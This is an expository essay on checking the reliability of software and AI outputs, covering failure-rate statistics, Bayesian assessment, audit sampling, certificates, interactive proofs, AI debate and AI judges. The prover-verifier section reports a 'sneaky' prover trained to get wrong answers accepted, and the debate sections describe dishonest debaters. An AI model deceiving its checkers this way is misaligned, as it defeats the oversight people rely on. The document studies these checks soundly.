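Even with plenty of independent results, showing that an error rate is very low takes many checks. Suppose a company wants to show that its AI agent deletes a customer's data in fewer than one in a million tasks. By the rule of three, it would need to check about three million tasks and find no deletions. At an hour each, the checks would take around 1,500 person-years.

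Safety engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, not counting software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

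Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider an assessor who has no prior opinion about a system and has watched it run for T hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without a failure is T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. The assessor would need to have already observed a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

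*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

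Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and for some software it is no longer absurd to run a million copies, which would cut the wait to a little over a year. But the copies would need inputs that resemble real use, and testers would need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Butler and Finelli point out that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. They make an exception for a system that rarely receives an input and that people can test much faster than it normally runs. If it gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years.

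Fixing errors as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the errors that cause failures most often show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

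Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing this.

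More common events take a manageable number of miles to test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show at the same confidence that a car matches the human rate. Testing can therefore measure frequent failures, but their rate may not predict the rate of rare ones. Nothing guarantees that a car with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones, or that an AI agent that seldom writes buggy code also seldom deletes a database.

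According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but also states that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The main reply to these calculations is that assessors usually have evidence besides the tests. They may know how the developers built the system, which parts have been proved correct, and how similar systems performed. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in.

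When tests show few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who tests a system for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing only if they more or less believed that from the start. They also doubt that past projects can justify such a belief. If the assessor began with no opinion about a method and it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only about 92% after ten successes.

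Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system's reliability after the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

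Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most p, and that n tests have shown no failures. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most some smaller value ε. The worst prior then places the whole of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from a good one. The remaining confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

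This has the same form as the formula for a passed check. The prior confidence θ replaces the base rate, the chance that a good system passes all n tests replaces s, and the chance that a barely unacceptable system passes them all replaces f.

With p at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence depends on θ like this:

| Prior confidence θ | Clean tests needed |
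|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |

The zero-error bound required 2,995 checks for the same failure rate, although its 95% means something different. Prior evidence can therefore save much of the testing if it is good, but may save nothing if it is weak. For extreme targets, the saving is too small to help. With θ at 0.9, p at one failure in a billion hours and ε at one in ten billion, the assessor still needs about 830 million hours without a failure. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain unattainable.

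The method requires a prior confidence, and for AI systems there may be little to base it on. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems with similar evidence turned out well, but a new model has few similar predecessors with a long record. They also hope that a self-driving car will have a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, but a language model that writes an analysis usually has nothing comparable.

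The basic model also assumes that the tests are independent and have the same chance of failure each time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that small departures from these assumptions can change the result greatly. They describe the conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another. For example, a prior that is cautious about the failure rate may not be cautious about the chance of completing the next thousand tasks without a failure.

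Poor records can also lead to wrong conclusions. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the records don't distinguish between the two, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Logs of AI work could have the same problem if they don't distinguish between a program that stops with an error message and one that returns a wrong number without warning.

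An assessor can also start with a claim about a short period of use and extend it as evidence accumulates. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this might work for a new aircraft. Flight tests before certification may amount to only about a thousand flights, far too few to establish reliability over the tens of millions that a successful type will make. But the regulator at first needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft will be in service. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. Developers could release an AI tool gradually in the same way, though the first users would be relying on the least evidence. The approach also requires the system to stay the same long enough to build up a record.

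When a system or its operating conditions change, assessors tend either to keep all of the old evidence or to discard it all. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give the old evidence partial weight. In its example, a self-driving car has operated safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the worst prior consistent with this and the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less.

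In that example the car's software stays the same, but in AI systems the model often changes. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to new versions, but the assessor still needs reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. A model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task.

### How a sample becomes invalid

A random sample supports a claim about the batch it came from. Applying the result to next month's work requires assuming that the work will be similar, and that assumption fails most clearly when the model changes. Companies that use AI through an online service may not notice when the provider updates the model under the same name. They should record the version with every audit and start a new count when it changes.

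The tasks can change while the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another because people use it differently. An AI system's reliability will also change if it handled routine requests during the audit and then gets harder ones because the audit went well. Stratified sampling helps because the auditor estimates the error rate separately for easy and hard tasks. If the share of hard tasks rises from 10% to 40% and the error rates stay at 0.5% for easy tasks and 10% for hard ones, the auditor can calculate the new overall rate, 4.3%, without checking more results.

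A sample gives less information when errors come in clusters. Suppose the auditor takes about ten results from each of 30 jobs, and a faulty instruction spoils either a whole job or none of it. The 299 checks then give little more information than 30 independent checks would, so finding no errors supports an error rate below about 10%, not below 1%. Drawing individual results at random from the whole batch avoids this problem when estimating that batch's error rate.

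Audits also fail when the producer can predict them. If auditors always read the first 20 pages, the producer will put any effort to do well in the audit into those pages. This can happen without cheating, because a team that corrects its instructions after every audit will gradually remove the kinds of errors that auditors look at and leave the others. It is therefore safer to choose the sample after the producer has delivered the work, using random numbers that nobody could have known in advance.

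The sample also has to include results that are hard to judge. Suppose the auditors draw 300 results, find 270 correct, and cannot decide about the other 30. The 270 correct results support an upper limit of about 1.1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence, but only among results that the auditors were able to judge. If all 30 undecided results are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 10%. A report should give both figures, because when experts can't fully check AI-generated work, the undecided results may be the ones that matter.

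Finally, auditors miss errors. Let d be the share of wrong results that they recognise as wrong. A wrong result then shows up in the audit with probability d, and the condition for a clean sample becomes

(1 − dp)^n ≤ 0.05

If auditors recognise only 30% of wrong results, roughly the rate at which *BMJ* reviewers found planted errors, they need 998 clean checks instead of 299 to show that the error rate is below 1%. With 299, they can show only that it is below about 3.3%.

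If the audit does find errors, dividing the observed error rate by d gives an estimate of the true rate. When auditors also reject a share a of the correct results by mistake, the observed rate r includes those false alarms, and the estimate becomes

p ≈ (r − a) / (d − a)

Suppose auditors reject 5% of a sample, and earlier tests showed that they recognise 60% of wrong results and reject 2% of correct ones. The estimated error rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 5.2%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out here, but they often won't. Tests that use planted errors tend to overstate d, the share of wrong results that auditors recognise, so the corrected error rate may still be too low.

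## Problems whose answers can be checked cheaply

Checking a random sample of a proof's steps will usually miss a single false one. But for some problems, a checker can catch any wrong answer with a small fraction of the work needed to find the right one, and without knowing how the answer was found. The checker can then be much weaker than the system that produced the answer.

### Answers that come with a certificate

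Nobody knows a practical way to factor a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. But if an AI system produces the two factors, a phone can check them by multiplying them in well under a second. The factors are a *certificate*, a piece of information that makes a claim quick to check. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this to reading a proof in a book, because the checker doesn't need to ask the author anything.

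Many problems in scheduling and chip design can be expressed as whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that a long list of conditions is met. With 1,000 variables there are 2^1000 possible assignments, too many to try. But if the producer supplies one that meets every condition, called a satisfying assignment, checking it takes one pass through the list.

Showing that no choice works is harder, because no single example can prove it. Solvers can instead output a machine-readable proof for a simple program to check. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". The first two imply A, since B is either true or false, and the last two imply not A for the same reason. These contradict each other, so no choice works. A solver's proof can contain millions of such steps. For some lists of conditions, every proof built only from steps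 like these is exponentially longer than the list.

If the checking program is correct, a certificate reduces the false acceptance rate f to zero. The formula for a passed check then gives a probability of 1 that the result is correct, however often the producer is wrong.

### Freivalds's test for a matrix product

A random check can be nearly as good as a certificate. Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, gives the matrix C. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test this without doing the multiplication again:

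1. Choose a vector r at random, with each of its n entries equal to 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

If C is right, the answers always agree. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the producer delivers 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors:

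| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

Half of the vectors expose the error, and at least half expose any wrong product, whatever its size. If an entry in column j of C is wrong, changing entry j of r from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the gap between the two answers in the wrong entry's row, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

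For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method of multiplying A and B takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty rounds of Freivalds's test take about 6 billion, or 0.6% as many. With the same 6 billion, an auditor could instead recompute 600,000 randomly chosen entries of C, at 10,000 multiplications each. C has 100 million entries, so if only one is wrong, the auditor has a 0.6% chance of finding it. Freivalds's test does much better because every entry of C can affect the result of every round.

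The bound holds for every wrong product, including one designed to deceive the checker. But the checker has to choose r after the producer delivers C, because a producer who knows r can easily construct a wrong C that passes. The test also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the two answers can differ slightly even when C is right, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, and small errors may pass.

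### Program checking and interactive proofs

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) turned this kind of test into a general method. The checker tests a program's answer for one input, and may run the same program on other inputs to do so. It almost always accepts if the program is right on every input, and almost always rejects if the answer being checked is wrong. A grant summary on Grantome describes this as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

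One example is a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, match, meaning they are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose the program answers that they differ. To test this, the checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled network and G. A correct program would report a match exactly when the checker had picked G. But if G and H do match, the shuffled network looks the same whichever one the checker picked, so the program has a one-in-two chance of being wrong. The checker can repeat the test until a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing, without working out for itself whether the networks match.

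Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, replace the program with a producer that may be dishonest and arbitrarily powerful. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) explains the two properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that the producer can convince the checker of a true statement, and soundness means that no producer can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability. Soundness therefore puts an upper limit on f. *iSMC* (2026) points out that the checker gains nothing from interaction unless its questions are random. If the producer could predict every question, it could write down all the answers beforehand as an ordinary certificate.

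The sumcheck protocol, the subject of *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), is a classic example. Suppose a producer claims that no choice of true or false for 30 variables meets a list of conditions. A standard translation turns the list into a polynomial that equals 1 for choices that work and 0 for the others. The claim is then that the polynomial's values over all 2^30 choices, about a billion, add up to 0. The check goes like this:

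1. The producer adds up the values over every variable except the first, which leaves a polynomial in the first variable alone, and sends it to the checker.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and confirms that the two values add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker puts in a random number instead and asks the producer to justify the resulting value in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After 30 rounds, every variable has a random value, and the checker calculates the original polynomial once to confirm the last claim.

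If the claimed total is false, the producer has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round to make the sum match it. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at three points at most, so at a random number the wrong one almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the producer then has to defend in the next round. If no variable occurs in more than three conditions and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near 2^61, a false claim passes all 30 rounds with probability below 1 in 10^16.

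Shamir proved in 1992 that such protocols exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (*State of the Art Report* (2023) gives the formal statement). These protocols make only the checking easy. With 300 variables, the checker would need only 300 rounds, but answering the first question would require adding up 2^300 values, which nobody could do.

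### The PCP theorem

In the sumcheck protocol, the checker has to question the producer repeatedly. The PCP theorem, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs", shows that a written proof can be checked without this exchange. Anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a few bits at random positions, and the number of bits doesn't grow with the length of the proof. If the claim is false, the check fails with at least a fixed probability, such as 1/2, whatever the producer wrote.

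In an ordinary proof, a false step leaves the other steps unchanged, but the rewriting spreads the error throughout the text. Roughly, it encodes the proof as the values of a low-degree polynomial at many points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few of these points, so changing one step of the original changes most of the rewritten text. The checker also uses the few bits it reads to test whether the text is a valid encoding.

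The rewriting requires an exact statement of the claim and a complete proof in which every step follows fixed rules. The producer also has to commit to the rewritten text before the checker chooses where to look, since otherwise it could make up bits that pass the check.

Ordinary prose has no exact rules, and there is no general procedure for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the word "not" from a 200-page report can reverse its conclusion without changing any other page. Programming languages do have exact rules, so whoever runs a program can in principle prove that it returned a given output on a given input. But this only shows that the computer followed the program, including any bugs in it. To check that the program does what its users need, someone has to write those needs down as an exact specification and prove that the program meets it. Once there is a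 complete formal proof, it is usually simpler to have a proof assistant check every step.

### Debate between AI systems

For work without exact rules, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who could not have found the answer alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function, the second disputes one call to a library, and the first quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. A human can quickly check that last claim without reading the rest of the code.

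In theory, a judge with limited time can decide very hard questions this way, but the original argument assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters can fail to find an error even when they know there is one. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number.

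Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to handle such cases. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches a question a human can judge. In the factoring example with q ranges, the estimator can give each range a 1/q chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't reliably point to a probability that is far off. In general, with a moderate amount of extra computation, an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover.

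The guarantee that an honest prover can win needs stronger assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim it makes, and its argument must be stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. But a conclusion that requires all of q smaller claims to be true has ρ = q, and the protocol saves much work only when ρ is well below q. The protocol is therefore poorly suited to long proofs in which every step matters. Both guarantees also assume that the human judges the final question correctly. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem that three of the authors later found and fixed.

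*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment with AI judges. One AI system solves a programming or logic problem, a second, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker one, the judge, decides whether it is right. The experiment compared this setup with one in which the solver argued for its own answer unopposed. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. The other two combinations showed no significant change.

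Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections, although five combinations are too few to establish this as a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised the share of human judges who picked the true one of two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%. The statements concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser gave no improvement. Guessing would have been right half the time, so debate mostly undid the judges' misconceptions. After reading a debate, 42% still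 chose the false statement, a far higher error rate than that of Freivalds's test.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Prover-verifier training is meant to make a model's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. They then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and repeated the cycle. The verifier became harder to fool as training went on. People with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training can produce a model that is better at deceiving people.

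In theory, the equilibria of such games are valid proof systems under certain conditions. But a particular training run may not reach an equilibrium, so a trained verifier's f is known only for the attacks somebody has tried. A model trained to be easy to check may also solve fewer problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver alone and trains a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. This made the solutions more legible without hurting accuracy, but the improvement was only qualitative, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

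*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a "self-proving" model that gives an answer and must then prove it correct to a verifier through an interactive proof. A person has written the verifier and proved it sound for every input and every model, so it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small, known probability. The rate at which the model proves its right answers is an average, which may change with different inputs.

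They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

Their best model gave the right answer for 98.6% of the test pairs and proved it for 96.0% of all pairs. Since this verifier never accepts a wrong answer, f was zero, and the false rejection rate was about 2.6%. The same kind of model without proofs was right 99.8% of the time, but its users would not have known which answers were wrong. The demonstration is small, because computers have long been able to find greatest common divisors quickly. Each new task also needs its own model and a verifier that somebody can write by hand.

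The guarantee is harder to extend to human checkers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which people don't do.

### Work for which nobody knows a cheap check

Much of the work people ask AI systems to do comes with no certificate. Elasky and colleagues name creative writing and experimental design as areas where automatic verification is hard, and they leave open whether their results apply there.

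A forecast of a 70% chance of recession next year has no certificate today, and even next year's outcome won't show whether 70% was the right number. A long series of forecasts from the same system can show whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but that is again a measure of average performance over many cases.

A design is partly checkable. An engineer can calculate whether a proposed bridge carries the required load without knowing how the AI system designed it. The claim that no cheaper bridge would meet the requirements is harder to check because it covers every possible alternative, and a checkable proof exists only if someone can state the whole problem mathematically. Whether the bridge will last also depends on weather, traffic and maintenance, which the calculation may get wrong.

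Causal claims are hard to check for a different reason. Suppose an AI system analyses health records and concludes that a supplement prolongs life, because people who take it live longer. The same pattern would appear if the supplement did nothing and healthier people were more likely to take it. A checker could confirm every number in the analysis and still not know which explanation is true. An experiment that assigned the supplement at random could settle the question, but it would take years.

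## AI systems as checkers

When a result comes with no certificate and experts have no time to read it all, people increasingly use another AI system, which researchers call an AI judge, to check whether it is right. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an AI judge as a language model that takes a piece of work and some context and returns a verdict: yes or no, a score, or a choice between two candidates. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that scores may miss small differences between candidates and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Comparing candidates in pairs avoids some of these problems, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

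For estimating reliability, a yes or no is the most convenient verdict, because it has a false acceptance rate f and a share s of correct results accepted. To measure them, experts label a random sample of results that the judge has also checked. Suppose they label 200:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| Wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

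Here the judge accepts 156 of the 160 correct results, so s is 97.5%, and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, so f is 60%. It agrees with the experts on 172 of the 200 results, or 86%, but a judge that accepted everything would agree on 80%. An accepted result is correct with probability 156/180, or about 0.87, compared with 0.80 before the check. Reports on AI judges often give only the agreement rate, which doesn't show how many wrong results the judge accepts.

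The experts' labels can also be wrong. If the experts and the judge overlook the same error, the result appears in the table as correctly accepted, so the measured f is too low.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the 200 results come from a batch of 10,000, and the judge accepts 88% of the other 9,800. It would be a mistake to conclude that 88% of them are correct, because this judge accepts many wrong results. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the labelled sample to remove the bias. With 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate is

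share correct ≈ judge's average on the unlabelled results + average of (expert's label − judge's label) on the sample

In the sample, the difference is +1 for the 4 correct results the judge rejected, −1 for the 24 wrong ones it accepted, and 0 for the rest. The average is −20/200, or −0.10, so the estimate is 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78. If the experts' sample is random, the judge's bias cancels out on average, however bad the judge is.

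The gain in precision is small. The expert labels alone give an estimate of 0.80 with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and the correction lowers the standard error to 2.6. With a worse judge, the correction could even make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. A refined version therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

share correct ≈ experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled results − judge's average on the sample)

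In this example the best λ is about two thirds, which gives 0.80 + ⅔ × (0.88 − 0.90), or about 0.79. The standard error falls to about 2.5 points, as if the experts had labelled 265 results instead of 200. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the truth, the best λ would be zero, and using the judge would not make the estimate worse. But estimating λ requires using the same expert labels, which adds some uncertainty when there are few of them.

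### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can achieve. Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. However many results the judge checks, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

In the example r is 0.5, so the factor is at most 1.33. The paper's main theorem shows that r² is at most one half for a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the producer it judges. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

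Suppose the producer gets 10% of its results wrong, and the judge gives a wrong verdict on 10% of all the results. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong result, and its only errors are rejections of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and the factor is 1.8. The factor gets closer to 2 as both error rates shrink.

The theorem assumes that experts label results drawn uniformly at random, that each result is either right or wrong, and that the estimate is unbiased and doesn't model individual questions. The theorem matters most when judging a result is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the producer, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The limit of 2 therefore may not apply to factoring and other problems whose answers are easy to check. But a better judge doesn't guarantee a larger saving. The judge in the example is right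 more often than the producer (86% against 80%) but saves only about a quarter of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the factor on two public tests, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot conversations. It stayed below 2, often far below, except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped consistently, but only slightly. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models people use. The limit is most likely to apply to the people who most need a judge because they have just acquired a producer better than any before it.

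Without a correction, a weak judge can even rank producers in the wrong order. This can happen on yes-or-no questions if several producers correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some others. Each additional right answer disagrees with the judge's, so the most accurate producer gets the lowest score.

### Stated confidence and judging across models

A producer can also say how confident it is in each result. Its stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten model runs on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, and eight runs on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. More confident answers were usually more accurate, but the stated confidence was far from calibrated.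 On MMMU-Pro, all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10 percentage points and the worst model by almost 60.

Auditors can still use stated confidence to group results for stratified sampling, because the groups only need to differ in accuracy. Choi and colleagues simulated each audit design 5,000 times by hiding the known answers and revealing only a few. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With 200 labels divided among the confidence groups in proportion to their size, the estimate of its accuracy was typically off by 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence requires roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same precision. With an equal number of labels from each group, the typical error was 4.56 points, which simple random sampling would match with only about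 75 labels. Equal allocation did worse because most answers came with high confidence, so it put most of the labels in small groups.

Checking only the low-confidence results, as some firms do, would save more labels but reveal nothing about the confident errors.

The same experiment had eight of the models judge one another's answers, which makes 56 pairs of producer and judge on each test. Human labels served to estimate the judge's s and f. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the share that is correct is then

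(q − f) / (s − f)

This is the formula for auditors who make mistakes, written in terms of correct results instead of wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit of the same precision. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer. On MMMU-Pro, no pair needed fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it as a judge would have required four times as many human labels as the random audit. It accepted too many of the wrong answers, and when s and f are close together, dividing by their difference magnifies small errors in the estimates.

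This comparison favours the judge because it ignores the price of the judge's work and assumes that auditors can decide how many correct and how many wrong answers to label before they know which are which. When Choi and colleagues include the judge's price, the six successful pairs pay off only if a human label costs more than a threshold, which ranges from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

But the poor results are also partly due to the formula. For the judge in the table of 200 results, the formula would require more than twice as many labels as a direct audit, while prediction-powered inference with the best weight requires about a quarter fewer than the audit. The weighted correction is therefore better for an auditor with a mediocre judge, because it can give the judge's verdicts less weight. Both methods estimate only the share of correct results in a batch, not which results are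 correct.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

Someone who relies on a single long proof or paper needs to know whether an AI judge would find an error in it. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a conference abstract about trust in AI-driven science, says that "current AI" detects only 21% of errors in manuscripts. The figure appears to come from SPOT, a collection of scientific papers with confirmed errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, according to the project's page, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Because o3 came out in 2025, the figure no longer describes current AI. Only 6.1% of o3's objections matched a known error, but SPOT counted all the others as false, including any that identified real errors nobody had listed.

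Newer systems do considerably better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 errors in proofs and equations from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). Comparing these results with o3's 21% overstates the progress, because o3's score covers all of SPOT, including many duplicated images, and the original grading was stricter. The set was also small, and Google was testing its own product.

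In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested how many of them twelve AI reviewers could find. The best found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. The choice of model affected the results most. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 11.9%, although the same Gemini model had found more than half of the errors in Google's test. With detailed instructions, Gemini found 37.3%. Two small models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3%.

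A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular model, set of instructions and kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that asking two weaker models to verify the paper, rather than just review it, raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The best AI rates are far above the roughly 30% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found, but this doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than human ones, because the papers and errors were different and some of the errors planted for the AI reviewers were blatant.

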